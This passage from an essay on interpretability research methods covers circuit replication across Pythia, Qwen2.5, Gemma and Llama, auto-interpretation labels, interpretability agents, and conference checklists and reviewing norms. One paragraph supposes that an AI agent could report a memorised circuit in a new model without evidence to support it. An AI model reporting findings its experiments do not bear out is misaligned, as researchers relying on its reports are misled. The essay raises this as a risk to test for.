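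In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, ablating one group of heads in the first layer removed at least 80% of performance on the indirect-object task and on factual recall. In three Pythia models, whose heads do not share keys and values, the same loss required ablating 2 to 5 heads for the indirect-object task and 4 to 135 for factual recall. The two families differ in several other ways, so the cause of this difference is unknown, and the ablations may also have damaged other abilities.

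A matching title would be "Circuit Localization in Pythia and Qwen2.5". The narrower claim is still useful because it gives other researchers a specific effect to look for. Testing a second model family for each attention design would strengthen the claim. For example, Llama 2 7B has standard attention and Llama 3.1 8B has grouped-query attention, so finding the same contrast between them would make a coincidence less likely.

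### Cheap tests and the order to run them

Authors who want to keep a broad claim don't always need a large budget. The table ranks four tests by cost.

| Order | Test | Cost | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prediction written down beforehand | Almost nothing | More confidence in the tests that follow |
| 2 | More seeds | Low if the developer has released them | A claim about one design at one size |
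| 3 | A second family of similar size | One more model, mostly the same code | A claim wider than one family |
| 4 | One larger model, decisive experiment only | The most memory and engineering | A claim that extends to that size |

Writing down a prediction matters more in a large model because there are more heads to search. If each head has a 1% chance of passing a loose test for name movers by luck, one or two of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would pass. In a model with 1,024 heads, about ten would, and the chance of none passing is $0.99^{1024}$, or about 1 in 30,000. A researcher who looks for name movers in the larger model will almost certainly find heads that pass, whether or not the mechanism exists.

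A useful prediction specifies a threshold and a comparison. For instance, a researcher could predict that ablating the ten heads that copy names most strongly will at least halve the margin between the names, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers will reduce it by less than a tenth. If ablating the name-copying heads reduces the margin by between a tenth and a half, the paper should report that the mechanism explains part of the behaviour.

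The next step is to test more seeds, because a component that disappears when only the seed changes is unlikely to support a general claim. Trott ran all 36 Pythia instances on a 2022 Mac laptop, which was possible because the models were small and the study only recorded attention. However, few developers release models trained from several seeds. An author who can test only one extra model should usually choose one from a second family, because results from Pythia alone can't support a claim about transformers in general.

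In the larger model, the author can repeat only the experiment on which the claim depends. For the indirect-object circuit, this would mean ablating the candidate name movers and the heads that steer them. The author could also ablate every head in turn. At the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for patching in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating each of the 1,024 heads on a batch of 32 sentences would take about six minutes on their four-processor machine, while ablating every pair of heads would take about two days. If the ablations have little effect, the author should check for backup heads before concluding that the mechanism is absent.

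### Reporting what was repeated in which model

A paper often contains several claims with different amounts of support. Olsson and colleagues handled this well by tabulating their evidence for small and large models. A more recent study of labels for sparse autoencoder features also keeps its claims separate.

Researchers usually have a language model label each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) asked whether a feature labelled for a concept also responds to it in other languages and scripts. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the script without changing the words. The dataset contained 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

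The main analysis compared the sets of features, $A$ and $B$, that two texts activated:

$J(A,B) = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

The overlap between two texts is the number of features they have in common divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If each text activates 22 features and they have 12 in common, the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. In Gemma-3-27B, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

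Karne then tested the labels of features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian. Each label described the sentence's content. At layer 53, these features failed to respond to an English paraphrase 7.3% of the time. They failed to respond to the Serbian version 25.6% of the time in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. The next table shows where Karne repeated each analysis.

| Finding | Gemma-3 27B | Gemma-3 1B and 12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
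|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with the same meaning activate overlapping features | Main result | Repeated | Repeated |
| Labelled features miss Serbian more often, especially in Cyrillic | Main result | Repeated | Not tested |

The Llama test changed several things at once, including the model family and how the sparse autoencoders were trained. Overlaps were lower in Llama. For the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, the average overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. But the broad pattern was the same, so Karne had evidence that the pattern carried over but the exact numbers did not. In the limitations section, Karne writes that the label failures are unconfirmed outside the Gemma family or beyond one labelling service.

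The abstract would still benefit from the five-step check. It names no model, and its last sentence describes what "auto-interpretation labels" reflect, as if the result covered all of them. The word "miss" also needs care, because Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. One miss in the paper involves a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" and a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Such misses probably reflect an incomplete label rather than a feature's failure to respond to its concept in Serbian. Incomplete labels don't affect the comparison between scripts, because the Latin and Cyrillic sentences have the same content.

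### Whether automation makes replication cheaper

Authors could test their claims on many more models if a program could analyse circuits with little human help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built on Claude Opus 4.1. It proposes hypotheses about a component, tests them with patching and other experiments, and revises them. The team gave it circuits from six published analyses, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B, and compared its explanations with those of the original researchers.

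The agent used about 14 tool calls per component. At that rate, examining 26 heads in each of ten models would take around 3,700 calls, which is far less work than ten human studies. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones but rarely matched them completely. Overall, it did no better than a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and explained them in a single step.

Haklay and colleagues gave the agent the components in advance, so it only had to work out what each one did. Someone testing a circuit in a new model would first have to find the components. Software such as the gradient-based search that Tigges and colleagues used can help, but errors in the search would carry over into the explanations.

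Memorisation is a more serious problem when checking the scope of a claim. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed specific heads in GPT-2 small and their functions without running an experiment. To test whether the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then fell substantially. The agent was using the evidence, but memory may have helped it when the evidence was poor.

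An AI agent trained on descriptions of the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small might report the same circuit in a new model even if the evidence doesn't support it. Automated replication could then make mechanisms look more universal than they are. Agents built on newer models may design better experiments, but their training data is also more likely to include the published results. A sensible control would be to give the agent shuffled results or an untrained model and check whether it still reports name mover heads.

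The published explanations aren't a perfect standard either. Tigges and colleagues classified one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a previous token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't depend on labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should barely change the model's output. This can help check how an agent has grouped heads within a model, but it can't directly show that heads in two different models correspond, because their parameters generally aren't interchangeable.

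For now, automation can reduce the labour of running experiments, but someone still has to check whether the agent's conclusions follow from them.

### Checklists, limitations sections and constraints on generality

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already asks authors to consider scope in a checklist required with every submission. NeurIPS (2022) told authors in its guidelines that claims should match results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and NeurIPS (2026) kept this wording. The guidelines allow authors to mention a broader goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve it. Researchers studying GPT-2 small can therefore say that they hope to help explain larger models.

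ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), requires a limitations section. Editors can reject a paper without one before full review. The section doesn't count towards the page limit. ACL Rolling Review also has a checklist for authors, largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021.

Psychologists have proposed a more specific instrument. In 2017, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay recommended that every empirical paper include a *constraints on generality* statement identifying the populations to which the authors expect the findings to apply. An interpretability paper would describe models and prompts instead of people. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, it could read:

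> We expect these heads to perform this task in the released GPT-2 small model, on short sentences that repeat one of two names. We have not tested other seeds, and our preliminary results suggest a different mechanism in GPT-2 medium.

Authors help other researchers more by stating where they expect a finding to hold and where it might fail than by warning generally that results may not hold in larger models. A specific statement also makes a later test easier to interpret. If someone retrains the model and doesn't find the attention heads described in the original study, the result extends that study without contradicting it.

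There is little evidence that any of these instruments narrows claims. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of a language model that checked submissions against the checklist and showed the results only to the authors. The trial tested the assistant, so it can't show how authors would have worded their papers without a checklist. The closest thing to evidence is that generic statements are less common in the medical journal *JAMA*, which tells authors to limit their conclusions, but other differences between journals could explain the low rate.

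A researcher could test the five-step checklist by asking a randomly chosen group of authors to complete it before submission, then having people who don't know which authors were asked compare the final abstracts with the evidence. Until someone does this, it seems wise to put the limits where readers will see them. Venkatesh's paper shows that an author can write an accurate limitations section and still leave a causal claim in the title. Naming the models in the abstract takes only a few words, and people who read no further will still see which models were studied.

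### What reviewers can fairly ask for

A reviewer can fairly ask an author to match a claim to its evidence, but it is usually unfair to ask for every experiment to be repeated on the largest available model, because a narrower claim may not need it. ACL Rolling Review's guidance to reviewers makes much the same distinction. Its list of common problems in papers includes "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs", and it asks authors to justify their choice of models by the scope of their claims. But it also tells reviewers that a paper "only needs to present sufficient evidence for the claim", and that other experiments belong among the suggestions. A reviewer who considers an extra experiment essential has to explain why the claim depends on it.

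Under the guidance, the same principle applies to closed models, so reviewers can reasonably request a comparison with one only if the comparison bears directly on the claim. Outsiders usually couldn't make such a comparison for a circuit study.

A reviewer of Venkatesh's paper could fairly ask for a corrected count for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a measure of ordinary language ability after the first-layer ablation, and a title that names the two model families. The rewritten claim doesn't require training matched models, which would be expensive. Asking for them would be fair if Venkatesh kept the claim that architecture drives the difference, because that claim depends on separating the effect of architecture from everything else. Reviewers can therefore let authors choose between narrowing a claim and running the experiment it requires.

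The guidance also warns reviewers against copying an author's stated limitations into a list of weaknesses, which would give authors a reason to hide them. A reviewer can still object when a limitation undermines a claim elsewhere in the paper, but should say which claim and how.

ACL Rolling Review is trying to get reviewers to follow these rules with REVAS, a program that comments on draft reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports that REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews in March 2026, and that the reviews improved after editing, as measured by REVAS itself. The March version checked general qualities such as specificity, and in May the developers added checks for unnecessary experiments, closed models and recycled limitations. REVAS has access only to the review, so it may detect a demand for a larger model but can't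 judge whether the paper's claim requires one.

Reviewers also influence whether failed replications get published. Under ACL's guidance, reproduction studies count as contributions even when they fail to reproduce the original result. NeurIPS (2026) has a separate category for negative results, but expects the results to be surprising and the analysis to go deeper than reporting that an experiment didn't work. A short paper showing that a known circuit is missing from a second model family might not meet that standard, even though it would provide the evidence needed to correct the scope of the original claim.
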